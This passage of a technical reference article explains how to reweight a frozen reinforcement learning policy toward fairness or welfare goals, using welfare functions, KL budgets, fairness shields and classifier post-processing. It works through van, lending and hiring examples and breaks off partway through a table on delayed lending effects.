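# Reweighting a fixed reinforcement learning policy to meet fairness or welfare criteria

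## Policies, returns and measures of fairness

Reweighting a fixed reinforcement learning policy can change how a trained agent treats the people it affects without retraining it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that makes a series of decisions and learns by trial and error which ones bring reward. Training produces a policy, which gives a probability to each action in each situation. Most agents learn from a single reward number, even when their decisions affect many people, such as drivers on a taxi platform or customers of a delivery firm. An operator who later finds that some of those people get very little can keep the trained policy and adjust the action probabilities when the agent chooses an action, so that actions that score better on welfare or fairness become more likely. The trained, frozen policy is the base policy (π0), and the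 adjusted one is the shaped policy (π'). Changing behaviour through the action probabilities rather than the reward is called policy shaping.

### One van, two users

For example, suppose a repair van works ten hours a day for two users, Ana and Ben. Each hour, the agent picks one of two actions, serving Ana or serving Ben. Ana lives near the depot, so the van completes 3 jobs in an hour with her, compared with 2 in an hour with Ben. The reward is the number of jobs done.

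The state is whatever the agent takes into account when it chooses, which here is only the number of hours left. The policy is like a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, where every row sums to one. The row for "two hours left" could have 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, and in this example all the rows are the same. Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes each row when the agent needs it.

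An episode is one complete run, here a day, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, but the van example does not. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. With two hours left, serving Ana brings 3 jobs now and, on average, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 in the last hour, so Q is 5.9. Q is 4.9 for serving Ben.

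When there are too many states to work this out by hand, a second learned function, the critic, estimates it. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the common actor-critic design, in which the actor selects actions, the critic estimates their value, and the actor uses those estimates to improve. The critic is also useful outside training, because it can be used to estimate how much better one action is than another in a given state.

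### What a summed reward hides

Recording each user's reward separately gives a reward vector of (3, 0) for an hour with Ana and (0, 2) for an hour with Ben. Adding these vectors over the day gives the return vector, which holds one total for each user. The training reward is the sum of the two entries of the reward vector, so an agent that maximises its total should spend all ten hours with Ana, for a return vector of (30, 0). The agent ignores Ben because an hour with him always earns less, even though nobody told it to ignore him.

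Training an agent to maximise total reward can produce very unequal returns. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, used the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train an agent to harvest four crops on a small grid, with the total harvest as its reward. It collected 700.32 units on average, of which 700.15 came from the best crop and 0.01 from the worst. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, warn of a similar pattern in taxi dispatch, where assigning trips by total profit can repeatedly give the good ones to the same drivers.

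Counting Ben's jobs for more is a poor fix because it switches the agent from serving only Ana to serving only Ben. If each of his jobs counts w times, an hour with him is worth 2w against Ana's 3, so the switch happens at w = 1.5. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same switch in a simulated world where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. An agent with a weighted-sum objective tended to neglect swords, but raising the value of a sword to 50 made it pursue swords and ignore gems.

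### Welfare functions

A welfare function, φ, turns a return vector into one number, usually giving more weight to those with lower returns. When returns vary between episodes, the result can also depend on whether one averages before or after applying φ. Five welfare functions recur in this literature, and three possible days for the van show how they differ.

The utilitarian sum adds the returns, so a day of (15, 10) scores 25. Maximin uses only the lowest return, so the same day scores 10.

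Nash welfare is the geometric mean of N returns, the N-th root of their product, so (15, 10) scores √150, or about 12.2. The sum of the returns' logarithms gives the same ranking, so Nash welfare is also called log welfare.

The α-fairness family has a parameter, α, that sets how strongly the function favours the worse off. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, give the usual form:

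φ(R) = Σ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≠ 1, and φ(R) = Σ log Rᵢ for α = 1.

This function is the utilitarian sum at α = 0 and log welfare at α = 1, and it approaches maximin as α grows without limit. Its raw values are hard to interpret (for α = 2, the day of (15, 10) scores −0.167), so Tu and colleagues rescale it so that a day on which everybody receives c scores c. The day of (15, 10) then scores 12.

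The generalized Gini welfare function (GGF) sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return:

φ(R) = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎, where w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0 and R₍₁₎ is the smallest return.

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained agents on this function from the start, with weights that halve at each rank. For two users the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so (15, 10) scores 10 × 2/3 + 15 × 1/3 = 11.7.

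| Day | Returns (Ana, Ben) | Sum | Maximin | Nash | α-fairness, α = 2 | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours for Ana | (30, 0) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five hours each | (15, 10) | 25 | 10 | 12.2 | 12 | 11.7 |
| Four for Ana, six for Ben | (12, 12) | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Nash welfare ranks equal hours first, while maximin and GGF rank equal returns first. Under α-fairness, equal hours rank above equal returns when α is below 2, the two tie at α = 2, and equal returns rank higher when α is above 2.

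Siddique and colleagues use GGF for reweighting. When an hour moves from Ana to Ben, she loses 3 jobs and he gains 2, so while he is behind, the move raises the score only if 2w₁ > 3w₂. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 meet this condition, but weights of 0.55 and 0.45 do not, and the highest score then goes to the day on which Ben gets nothing (13.5, against 12 for equal returns). GGF therefore has a threshold at the same ratio, 1.5, as the crude weighted sum. Above that ratio, the weighted sum is highest when Ben gets every hour, whereas GGF is highest at equal returns, because the larger weight moves to Ana once Ben overtakes her. An operator who uses GGF therefore decides how much neglect to tolerate by choosing the weights.

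The other functions also have problems. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) object to maximin in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* because people who are hard or impossible to satisfy can take up all the effort. For example, if an hour with Ben completed only a tenth of a job, maximin would still give him nine of the ten hours.

Nash welfare is scale-invariant, so multiplying all of Ben's rewards by 50 doesn't change the ranking of days. This is why the Nash agent that Fan and colleagues trained kept roughly the same mix of resources when swords went up in value. But Nash welfare has no meaning for negative returns, and negative rewards are common. A traffic-light controller, for instance, usually learns from waiting times with a minus sign. Adding a large enough constant to every return makes them all positive, but it can also change the ranking. For example, adding 100 to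 each entry in the table puts (30, 0) on top, with a Nash welfare of about 114 compared with 112 for equal returns.

### Three requirements, and where the sum fails

Siddique and colleagues (2020) require a fair solution to have three properties. Efficiency means that no other available outcome gives somebody more without giving anybody less. Impartiality means that the score does not depend on who receives which amount, so (15, 10) and (10, 15) must score the same. Equity is the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which says that the score must rise when a better-off person gives a worse-off one an amount smaller than the gap between them.

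The plain sum passes the tests of efficiency and impartiality but fails on equity. Moving one job from Ana to Ben turns (15, 10) into (14, 11) and leaves the sum at 25. GGF weights the worse-off person's gain by w₁ and the better-off person's loss by w₂, so the score rises by w₁ − w₂, here from 11.7 to 12. Nash welfare also rises, from 12.2 to 12.4. Maximin rises in this case, but with three users, a transfer between the two who are better off leaves the minimum unchanged, so maximin does not always meet the strict principle.

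Axioms narrow the choice of φ, but the result depends on which axioms are chosen. The sum fails the transfer principle if a transfer must raise welfare, but it satisfies the weaker form stated by Cousins and colleagues, in which a transfer must never lower welfare. Tu and colleagues also include the plain average in their class of fairness measures. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different set of four axioms and prove that only Nash welfare satisfies them all, which rules out minimum welfare and GGF.

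### Group criteria

A different tradition starts from yes-or-no decisions about members of groups: to hire or reject, to lend or refuse. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires the same rate only among those who qualify, for example those who would repay the loan. In symbols, with D = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a qualified person and A for the group:

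- demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)
- equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, with 50 qualified in one group and 20 in the other, and the employer hires half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. This satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, since the overall hiring rates are 25% and 10%. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfectly accurate predictor, and that an employer can satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other.

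Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, apply demographic parity and equal opportunity to agents by computing the rates over a history of decisions. Their fairness score is the negative of the gap between two groups, so zero is perfect. Measuring demographic parity requires only a record of who received which decision, while equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, which an employer rarely learns about the people it rejected.

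These criteria differ from welfare functions because they compare rates, which don't measure how a decision affects the person concerned. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) writes demographic parity as a function to maximise, equal to one minus the gap between the selection rates. An agent that refuses everybody then gets the top score. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which a mortgage would harm a third of a disadvantaged group because default leads to eviction. α-fairness never selects more than two thirds of that group, however large α is, but demographic parity at an overall approval rate of 80% would give harmful loans to some of the remaining third. A parity criterion therefore needs to be combined with a performance goal, while a welfare function already includes a trade-off between the total benefit and its distribution.

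### Measuring inequality and change

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean, and a lower value means more equal returns. The three days in the table have CVs of 1, 0.2 and 0. The CV doesn't measure how large the returns are. Returns of (1, 1) and (12, 12) have the same CV, so readers also need the total and the minimum. The scale also varies between papers. When one crop out of four gets everything, this formula gives about 1.73, but Siddique and colleagues report 0.9997 for the one-crop harvester, so their scale appears to end at 1.

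To say how far a shaped policy has moved from the base policy, researchers use the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). In a given state it is

KL(π' ‖ π0) = Σ π'(a) log( π'(a) / π0(a) ),

summed over the actions. It is zero when the two policies agree. If π0 gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.1, a shaped policy of 0.8 and 0.2 lies at a divergence of 0.04, and an even split lies at 0.51. The order matters, since swapping the two policies in the second case gives 0.37. And if π' gives any probability at all to an action that π0 never takes, the divergence is infinite.

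### Why leave the policy frozen?

Given a welfare function, one could train a new agent on it. The usual argument against this is that retraining takes computation, time and data. Of the arguments against retraining, this one has the least support from experiments so far, because the test environments are small and Siddique and colleagues were able to train a GGF version of every agent for comparison. It is stronger for a large system that took months to train.

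Lack of access is harder to overcome. Hardt and colleagues note that the training data and internal workings of a credit score are often not public, so an outsider has only the score itself. Their correction for one-off decisions therefore adjusts the output without changing the training. Similarly, the operator of a licensed agent may be able to read its action probabilities but not retrain it.

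A regulator may also demand compliance before the agent can be retrained, and the people affected may come forward only after it is deployed. Even when fairness is considered from the start, Cimpean and colleagues argue that people cannot easily say in advance how much performance they would give up for a given gain in fairness. With a frozen policy, the operator can vary the strength of the adjustment (λ), look at the results, and set λ to zero to restore the base policy.

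Finally, clients who disagree about the right criterion can share the same base policy, provided that each has scores that fit its own criterion. For example, a city that runs the van might insist on maximin, while a private firm might accept a mild correction to the sum.

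## The formal definition of the shaping problem

An operator who wants to reweight a trained agent must be able to query the base policy for the probability π0(a | s) of each action a in any state s, and to observe the reward vector while the agent is running. Some methods add an offline phase before deployment, in which a critic learns welfare scores from recorded episodes. Others take their scores from existing value estimates.

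The operator may change only the probabilities with which the agent chooses its next action. The environment and the available actions stay the same. The new probabilities can depend on information that π0 does not use, most importantly R_t, the vector of each person's total reward so far in the episode. The shaped policy then has the form π'(a | s, R_t).

This restriction rules out very little. If π0 gives every action a nonzero probability, every policy is a reweighting of it, including one that serves Ben all day. The definition must therefore also specify how π' has to relate to π0. The three versions below use a distance, the reward and the number of changed decisions to do this.

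### Three versions

Version (a) sets a budget, ε, for the KL divergence and looks for the most welfare within it:

maximise W(π') subject to E[KL(π' ‖ π0)] ≤ ε,

where W is a measure of welfare and the average runs over the states that the agent visits. Suppose the van's base policy gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.1 in every hour, so that they get 27 and 2 jobs a day on average. A budget of 0.045 lets Ben's probability rise to about 0.2, for average returns of (24, 4). A budget of 0.51 allows roughly an even split, for (15, 10). This version suits an operator who trusts the base policy and has no figure for how fair is fair enough. Its weakness is that the budget limits how far the probabilities move but not what the move costs, and two changes with the same KL divergence can cost very different amounts of reward.

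In version (b), the operator fixes a fairness threshold, c, and keeps as much reward as possible:

maximise J(π') subject to F(π') ≥ c,

where J is the expected total reward and F is a fairness measure, such as the lowest average return. If a contract promises Ben 8 jobs a day on average, the van has to choose him with probability 0.4, and the total falls from 29 jobs to 26. This version suits an operator who has to meet a legal or contractual minimum, and constrained reinforcement learning supplies methods for it. The base policy doesn't appear in the formula, so π' may move as far from it as the threshold demands. The problem may also have no solution. The van can do at most 20 jobs for Ben in ten hours, so no policy meets a threshold of 25.

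Version (c) counts changes to single decisions and imposes the fairness limit on every run:

minimise E[cost of changed decisions] subject to B(τ) ≤ κ for every run τ,

where a run τ is the full record of one episode, B measures its bias and κ is the limit. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, use this definition for a fairness shield, a separate program that can override the decisions of a deployed system. If every override costs the same, the cheapest shield is the one that changes the fewest decisions. Their running example is a company that hires staff for a bilingual service team, one candidate at a time, under a rule that the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10% of the team. A team of twenty may end up with 11 and 9, but not with 12 and 8.

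For each candidate, the shield receives only the person's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. It can therefore supervise a system that doesn't reveal its probabilities, which version (a) cannot do. Keeping costs low also requires an estimate of how likely each kind of candidate is to come next. Cano and colleagues point out that an error in this estimate can raise costs but does not break the fairness guarantee.

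A limit on every run is much stricter than a limit on the average. The van's base policy gives Ben one hour a day on average, so it already meets a rule requiring that average. But on about 35% of days (0.9 to the power of 10) he gets nothing. A shield can guarantee him an hour every day by stepping in at the last hour and overriding the agent only if Ben is still waiting. This changes one decision on those 35% of days and none on the others. Cano and colleagues argue that regulators tend to check what actually happened over a fixed period, such as a quarter or a year, so an operator cannot defend a bad quarter by pointing to the average of many hypothetical ones.

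Even an unbiased decision-maker can break such a limit by chance. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so that each should get half of the placements, within a tolerance of 0.1. If a fair coin decides each placement, one company's share after twenty placements lies outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 in about 26% of runs. The paper's energy shield is a softer form of version (c), because it keeps the share within the range with high probability instead of in every run. It overrides decisions with a probability that grows as the record becomes more lopsided.

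### The 2026 definition and its assumptions

Siddique and colleagues (2026) define their problem as finding the policy with the highest φ(E[R]) among those that only reshape the action probabilities of π0. This definition has the gap described above, since almost any policy counts as a reshaping of π0. They then close the gap by adding a KL budget, which makes their problem an instance of version (a).

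The method also approximates the objective. The welfare of π' depends on which states π' will visit, which are unknown before π' exists, so the method averages over the states that π0 visits. The solution to this simplified problem is exponential reweighting, with the strength λ determined by the KL budget. The budget also means that an action with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability under π'. For example, if the van's base policy never chose Ben, reweighting could not send the van to him.

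The definition comes with three assumptions:

- The operator can query the frozen base policy for its action probabilities or its action values.
- The reward used in training splits into components, and the operator can observe those components at deployment.
- There is an offline phase, in which the critic learns from episodes that the base policy generates with a little added exploration.

The first assumption fails for systems that return only a final decision, such as a licensed service that outputs "approve" or "refuse". A shield is the natural choice for such systems. The definition also covers only finite lists of actions. Siddique and colleagues (2020) included a data-centre task in which each action is a vector of bandwidths for 16 computers, so the operator would have to reshape a probability density instead of a list of probabilities.

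The assumption about visible rewards is harder to meet, because the rewards must be broken down by person and measured promptly. A taxi platform meets it by logging each driver's fares as they come in. A lender doesn't, because it learns whether a loan was good for the borrower only years later, after it has decided on the next applicants. Such late data can still help train a critic, but the running total R_t isn't available when the agent has to act. Some rewards also have no separate components for each person. If the van's agent had learned from a daily satisfaction rating by the depot manager, nobody could say how much of a rating of 7 belonged to Ben.

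Despite its name, the offline phase involves interacting with the environment. Siddique and colleagues (2026) collect their data by running the base policy and mixing in uniformly random actions, because a policy that nearly always does the same thing produces too little variety for the critic to learn from. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital or a power grid, even a small share of random actions may be unacceptable, and the operator may have only old logs.

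*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) works under that restriction. It learns from a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the environment, and maximises the welfare of expected returns minus a penalty for straying from the data. This resembles version (a) with a penalty in place of a budget, but the penalty measures the distance between the situations and actions that the new policy would produce and those in the dataset. In a grid world with three goals, FairDICE learned from 300 episodes recorded from a policy that moved at random. The resulting policy visited the goals almost equally, scoring 0.996 on Jain's index, where 1 means perfect equality. The version that maximised the plain sum scored 0.5, and its total return was only about 5% higher. However, FairDICE trains a new policy, which an operator with a frozen agent hoped to avoid.

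### Averaging before or after the welfare function

When returns vary between episodes, W in version (a) can be defined in two ways. The operator can compute the welfare of each episode and then average, which gives expected welfare, E[φ(R)]. Many papers call this criterion expected scalarised returns (ESR). The operator can also average the return vectors first and compute the welfare of the result, which gives the welfare of expected returns, φ(E[R]). Many papers call this scalarised expected returns (SER).

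The choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose, for example, that GGF has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and there are two users. One policy flips a coin at the start of each episode and gives 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The other gives each user 4 in every episode.

| Policy | Returns in an episode | Expected welfare | Average returns | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
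| Coin flip | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 2.5 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Equal shares | (4, 4) | 4 | (4, 4) | 4 |

Whoever wins the flip, the episode scores 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so expected welfare is higher with equal shares, which score 4. But each user gets an average of 5 from the coin over many episodes, so the welfare of expected returns is higher with the coin, at 5 compared with 4.

The coin scores higher on the second criterion because GGF is concave: a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Averaging the welfare of two outcomes gives a point on the line, and taking the welfare of the average outcome gives the point on the graph above it. Jensen's inequality states this for every concave φ and any number of outcomes:

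E[φ(R)] ≤ φ(E[R]).

For GGF with two users, one can also show directly that the welfare of expected returns is at least as large as expected welfare. GGF equals the lower of two weighted sums, 0.75R₁ + 0.25R₂ and 0.25R₁ + 0.75R₂, because the larger weight goes to the user with the lower return. Expected welfare is the average of the lower sum in each episode, while the welfare of expected returns is the lower of the two sums' averages over all episodes. Taking the lower sum in each episode can't give a higher average than using the same sum in every episode.

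The two criteria agree if the same user is worse off in every episode, because the same weighted sum then applies throughout. The van's base policy is such a case in practice, since Ben ends the day ahead of Ana only about once in a hundred thousand days. The criteria differ more as the shaped policy approaches equality. With GGF weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a van that chooses Ben with probability 0.6 in every hour has average returns of (12, 12), whose welfare is 12. But some days favour Ana and others Ben, so expected welfare is only 11.0. For a linear function such as the plain sum, the two criteria always agree, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes.

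### Fair chances or fair outcomes

Fan and colleagues argue for expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only across episodes. The loser of the coin flip ends up with nothing, even though the coin was fair. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the same point about medical treatment. Each patient goes through the treatment once, so a good average over many patients doesn't help someone for whom it went badly.

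The argument for maximising the welfare of expected returns is based on users having fair chances. Before the flip, both users can expect 5 from the coin and only 4 from equal shares, so an operator who maximises expected welfare picks the policy that is worse on average for both. Siddique and colleagues (2020) apply their efficiency requirement to average returns, so equal shares fail it. They define a fair policy as one that maximises the GGF of expected returns, and treat expected GGF only as a lower bound on this objective.

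Siddique and colleagues (2026) go further and write that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear. This is a poor argument, because both criteria use the same non-linear function and expected welfare is the more demanding of the two. By Jensen's inequality, a policy with an expected welfare of 4 must have a welfare of expected returns of at least 4, but the coin flip shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

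The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximise than expected welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best value unless P = NP. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a task for an agent, in which each state presents one item and each action gives it to one user. Finding a nearly optimal policy would then solve a division problem already known to be hard. They add that an efficient algorithm exists for maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns.

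Much of the disagreement depends on how long an episode lasts and whether the same people are there for the next one. Suppose the coin is flipped daily between the same two users, and the operator treats several days as one episode. Over two or three days, the coin's expected welfare is 3.75 per day, still below the 4 from equal shares. Over four days it is 4.06, and over a hundred days it is 4.80, because each user's wins and losses cancel out. So an operator who insists on fair outcomes but accepts measuring them over a week would also choose the coin. If the two users are new each day, no one's wins and losses cancel out, and the average describes an entry in the return vector rather than any one person's return.

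Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can call for more than one time period. In their example, a firm's three workers share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. The most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to 17.5 a day and the other two to 28 and 56, so judged by daily doses alone, the most skilled worker should do it every time. After thirty days, however, that worker has taken in 525, which is over the monthly limit. Scheduling by monthly totals alone can also cause harm, because it can allow dangerous single days.

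*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) had already partly filled what Mertens and colleagues describe as a gap in the literature, the combination of timescales. Its objective is G(E[F(R)]), where F applies to each episode's returns and G to the averages. This is the welfare of expected returns if F leaves the returns unchanged and G is the welfare function, and expected welfare if the two are swapped. An operator who cares about both can make F and G non-linear. The objective covers single episodes and long-run averages, but not limits on individual steps, such as the daily dose.

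### Randomising or remembering

The two criteria also call for different kinds of policy. Kim and colleagues (2026) show this in a two-step task with three actions and log welfare, which ranks outcomes by the product of the two users' returns. Two actions each favour a different user and give a product of 9, while the third is balanced and gives 16. The balanced action is therefore best for expected welfare. The best policy for the welfare of expected returns instead picks each of the two unbalanced actions half of the time, which raises the product of the average returns to 25. No deterministic policy reaches that value.

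Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can always maximise the welfare of expected returns, though it may have to be stochastic. Shaping for this criterion therefore does not need the running total.

To maximize expected welfare, a policy generally has to take into account what each user has already received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao) gives an example in which one user has received 10 and the other nothing, and the agent can now give either 10 to the second user or 5 to each. With GGF weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first option leads to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second to (15, 5), which scores 7. If neither user had received anything yet, the first option would score 2 and the second 5, so the ranking would reverse. In the van example, choosing Ben at random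 with probability 0.6 gave an expected welfare of 11.0, but a policy that counts the hours and gives Ben exactly six scores 12 on both criteria.

### What the 2026 method optimises

Siddique and colleagues (2026) state the welfare of expected returns, φ(E[R]), as their goal, but their derivation leads to expected welfare, E[φ(R)]. Their critic learns how much each step adds to the welfare of the running total. Over an episode, these additions sum to the welfare of that episode's returns, so averaging over episodes gives E[φ(R)]. They call the two objectives equivalent, which is true when φ is linear or when the same users are worse off in every episode, but not in general.

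The evaluation again uses the other criterion, averaging the return vectors of 100 test episodes before applying GGF. The method raises the expected GGF of individual episodes, but the reported score is the GGF of the average returns, which by Jensen's inequality is at least as high. A shaped policy could therefore score well even if it gave one species almost no return in half of the episodes and the other species almost no return in the rest.

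The comparison with agents trained on GGF from the start has a similar problem. Siddique and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their version of DQN (deep Q-network, an algorithm that learns action values) optimises expected GGF, whereas their versions of PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) optimise the GGF of expected returns directly. The shaped agents therefore share a criterion with the DQN agent but not with the other two. This probably matters little in the harvest task, because a single crop dominates the returns even after shaping. It could matter more in the two-species task, where shaping brings the populations closer together and the more numerous species may differ between episodes.

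## Correcting single decisions after training, and why sequences are harder

Adjusting a frozen system's outputs is an idea from classification, where a program makes one decision about each person, such as approving or refusing a loan. Hardt and colleagues showed how to correct a finished classifier using only its decision and the person's group. Their equal opportunity criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires this for people who would default.

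### Four probabilities and a linear program

Suppose a lender has 100 urban and 100 rural applicants, and half of each group would repay. The lender's classifier approves 40 of the 50 urban applicants who would repay but only 30 of the 50 rural ones. It also approves 10 urban and 15 rural applicants who would default.

The correction randomises each decision. With probability q₁ it approves a person whom the classifier approved, and with probability q₀ it approves a person whom the classifier refused. Each of the two groups has its own pair, so there are four probabilities to find. If the classifier approves a share t of a group's repayers, the corrected share is q₁t + q₀(1 − t), and the same formula applies to defaulters. The fairness conditions and the expected number of errors are linear in the four probabilities, so linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can find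 the values that meet the conditions with the fewest expected errors.

Here the best solution leaves the rural decisions alone (q₁ = 1, q₀ = 0). For urban applicants q₁ is 0.7 and q₀ is 0.2, so the lender withdraws 30% of the approvals and reverses 20% of the refusals:

- urban repayers approved: 40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 30
- urban defaulters approved: 10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2 = 15

Both figures now match the rural ones, but the expected number of errors rises from 55 to 70. All the extra errors affect urban applicants, and rural applicants gain nothing.

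Equal opportunity alone results in fewer expected errors, 62.5, but two very different corrections reach that figure. The lender can withdraw a quarter of the urban approvals, or it can approve half of the rural applicants whom the classifier refused. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the program for equalized odds can also have more than one solution. Because both corrections produce the same number of expected errors, the lender needs a further criterion, such as a welfare function, to choose between them.

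To find the four numbers, the lender needs past records that include each person's group and whether they repaid. After that, the lender needs only the classifier's output and the person's group. If the classifier gives a score instead of a yes or no, the method sets a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes deciding at random for scores at the boundary.

### Projection gives a reweighting

A later method has a clearer link to exponential reweighting. In *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) look for the classifier that meets a set of fairness limits while keeping its probabilities as close as possible to the original classifier's. They call this a projection. The method also works for decisions with more than two outcomes, such as exam grades, and for several overlapping groups.

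If KL divergence measures the closeness, the solution has a simple form. Let h₀(c | x) be the original probability of outcome c for person x. The corrected probability is

h'(c | x) = h₀(c | x) × exp(−Σₖ μₖ Gₖ(x, c)) / Z(x).

Gₖ(x, c) measures how much giving this person outcome c contributes to breaching limit k. The multiplier μₖ is the weight on that limit, and it is zero if the limit has no effect on the solution. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This is exponential reweighting with outcomes in place of actions. With a single limit, μ corresponds to the strength λ and −G to the score.

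For demographic parity with known groups, the exponent depends only on the group and the outcome, so the correction multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor is 2, an approval probability of 0.2 becomes 0.33, 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.9 becomes 0.95. The probability changes most for applicants the classifier was unsure about. Alghamdi and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the group when it is unknown at decision time.

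The formula comes from earlier work that assumed exact knowledge of the population. Alghamdi and colleagues contribute an algorithm that estimates the multipliers from a sample, and they ran it on more than a million records from Brazil's national school exam. In their two-class tests, the strongest competing method refits the classifier several times, which a lender with a frozen model cannot do.

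### How much does correcting late cost?

A correction can only use information that remains in the classifier's output. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that this limit can ruin the correction. In a version of the paper's example, half of all applicants qualify for a job. Group membership matches qualification 90% of the time, and a test result matches it 80% of the time in each group.

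A classifier trained to make the fewest errors ignores the test and accepts everybody in one group and nobody in the other, which is wrong 10% of the time. The only correction that equalises the rates is to give everyone the same chance of acceptance, which is wrong half of the time. Yet an employer who used the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 20% of the time. Woodworth and colleagues can construct cases where the corrected classifier is no better than chance and a fair alternative is close to perfect.

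The failure depends on the classifier giving only a yes or no. If it gave accurate probabilities, they would be 0.97 or 0.69 in one group, depending on the test result, and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other. A cut-off of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second would recover the test result exactly. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting the best possible probability estimates gives the best possible fair classifier. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example, in which the model is too simple to use both features. It keeps group membership and drops the test, so even its probabilities don't reflect the test result. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, with a correction afterwards to remove any remaining discrimination.

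In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether this happens on real data. (Hardt also helped develop the original correction.) They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each, mostly from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. For each dataset, they combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods, giving 20 variants, and trained each with 50 random settings.

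Cruz and Hardt argue that two problems had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared correction with another method that had started from a more accurate model, and they required exact equality from correction but only approximate equality from the other method. To deal with the unequal starting points, Cruz and Hardt used "unprocessing", which means choosing the group cut-offs that make a model as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. They did this to every model, including those trained for fairness. They then took the most accurate model and corrected it to each level of inequality, using a linear program that allows a chosen gap between the groups' rates.

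On every dataset, the corrected versions of that one model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. In three of the five main census tasks, however, a fairness method had produced the most accurate model. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to those methods finding better scores, perhaps because they use more computation. One of the best-performing fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

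This is strong evidence that late correction loses little accuracy on tabular data, where standard methods probably produce scores close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text. The evidence is weaker for agents, because a trained policy that almost always picks the same action resembles the yes-or-no classifier in the job example. Its probabilities contain little information about how good the other actions are. Welfare scores can supply some of this information if they come from a critic that takes the full state into account.

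### A fair decision that does harm later

These results all assume that decisions don't change the population. In a sequence, an action affects the next state, so a correction also changes which situations come up later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest case, in which a bank lends once and this changes its applicants' credit scores.

In their model, each applicant has a score and a chance of repayment, ρ, that rises with it. The bank gains from a repaid loan and loses more from a default. In their simulations, the borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects to profit only if ρ is above 0.8. Applicants between these values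 would benefit on average from loans that would lose the bank money, while loans to those below two thirds would hurt both sides.

Suppose a minority group has the following applicants, with the profit on a repaid loan as the unit:

| Applicants per 100 | Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
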